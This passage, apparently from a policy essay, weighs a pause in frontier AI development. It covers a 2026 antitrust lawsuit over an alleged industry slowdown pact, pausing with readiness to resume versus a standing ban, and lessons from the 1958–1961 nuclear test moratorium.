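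That warning soon proved realistic when, on September 18, 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) identifies paying subscribers as the people who may have lost out. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, found that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, contains no internal documents and does not call their safety concerns fake. Amodei had written that some safety talks would need a narrow antitrust waiver, which the plaintiffs cite as proof that the companies knew the risk. Two days later, Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would not wait for a waiver, and the plaintiffs cite this as proof of intent.

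The government has shown little sympathy for the companies' request for an antitrust exemption. In September, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The next month, the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" and proposed their own structure for safety talks.

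A full antitrust exemption may not be necessary. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed one but thought guidance from the agencies would help, for example a letter reviewing a specific plan before the companies carry it out. One of them recalled that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that limited competition. Guidance would not stop private lawsuits, though. Until a court or Congress settles the question, American companies cannot count on a joint pause as an option, even if engineers solve verification.

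### Pausing while ready to resume

A government could also pause now and pay to stay ready to resume. It could set an end date, let safety research continue, and keep the staff, chips and power connections in place. Bostrom describes a modest version for two countries that are nearly level in AI development. Both would suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors confirmed that their biggest data centers were idle.

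Amodei argues that researchers could make better use of such a period now than in 2023, when others first proposed a pause. He writes that studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, but that researchers can learn a great deal from current models.

Staying ready to race is worth the loss from a slow restart multiplied by the chance of wanting to restart. Suppose letting staff and facilities go would reduce the value of racing later by 40 if the technology turned out to be benign. A government should then spend up to 0.7 × 40 = 28 on readiness at a hazard of 0.3, but only 16 at a hazard of 0.6. People who think AI is very dangerous therefore have less reason to fund readiness, and some of them would rather not have it at all.

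The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, takes the opposite approach. According to an article in the magazine Reason, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. It has not become law. Congress could repeal such a ban, so the formal right to resume would remain, but unlike a pause with an end date, the ban would continue if Congress did nothing.

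Supporters of a standing ban see the difficulty of resuming AI development as an advantage, because a government that can easily resume will face pressure to do so from investors, armed forces and its own fear of rivals, perhaps before anyone has made the technology safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known advocates of a global ban, would extend it to the computing infrastructure and to research on better algorithms, which would leave much less to restart. Häggström compares AI developers to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Since the driver can't see the edge, he says, slowing down is not enough and the car has to stop.

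Suppose that in the base example a pause reveals whether the technology is hazardous, but the government has a chance *e* of resuming even if it is. The pause is then worth 63 − 63*e*, which is never less than the 0 from a permanent ban. If the disaster is ten times as bad, at −2,000, the pause is worth 63 − 603*e*, and a ban is better once *e* exceeds about 10 percent. Someone who expects extinction and distrusts politicians can therefore reasonably commit to a ban, even though it gives up the freedom to decide later.

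An international body with wide discretion might also keep postponing AI, with a fresh reason each time. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait another moment. With an end date, the body would have to justify each extension.

### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–1961

In late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban. They had no treaty and no inspectors. At the end of 1959, President Dwight Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume, but promised to give notice first. American laboratories kept designing weapons. Los Alamos also ran tiny experiments to check that existing bombs would not explode by accident. The nuclear energy released in each was less than the energy in a pound of high explosive.

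The Soviet Union secretly prepared to resume nuclear testing. Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told the weapon scientists of his decision in July 1961. The government announced it on August 30 and tested a bomb on September 1. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, of about 50 megatons.

The United States tested a weapon underground two weeks after the first Soviet test, but its first test in the atmosphere came on April 25, 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet test. Some of that delay was deliberate, since President John F. Kennedy first offered a ban on atmospheric tests and did not announce his decision to resume them until March. But he also said in that announcement that a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never take place.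 His government had looked into keeping whole laboratories on standby and found it impossible.

The delay did limited harm. Kennedy said the Soviet tests had not by themselves given the Soviet Union superiority, though they had produced data its scientists could use for years. An eight-month delay in AI could matter more, since it is longer than the average American lead over Chinese models.

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff made their support conditional on four safeguards: an active program of underground tests, modern laboratories that could keep good scientists, the ability to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and better means of detecting violations. President Kennedy accepted them, and the Senate approved the treaty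 by 80 votes to 19. The United States maintained a base for atmospheric tests at Johnston Atoll in the Pacific for years, but never tested in the atmosphere again.

Readiness was probably easier to maintain after 1963 because the laboratories still had weapons to test. This continued testing also limited what the treaty achieved. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the United States carried out roughly twice as many tests after it as before, and weapon designs kept improving.

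A pause in AI involves a similar trade-off. If governments forbid only the largest training runs, engineers can stay in practice on smaller ones, but better algorithms will add to the overhang. If governments forbid all training, progress slows more, but engineers may leave or lose their skills.

The moratorium also shows why inspectors should look for preparations as well as violations. American officials learned of the first Soviet test at once, but by then the Soviet Union was ready for dozens more. If an AI pause allows both sides to stay ready to restart, both will have chips and staff standing by, so neither can treat these as evidence of cheating. They could instead agree on how quickly each may restart, let inspectors check this, and rehearse their own restarts to learn whether they would take weeks or most of a year.
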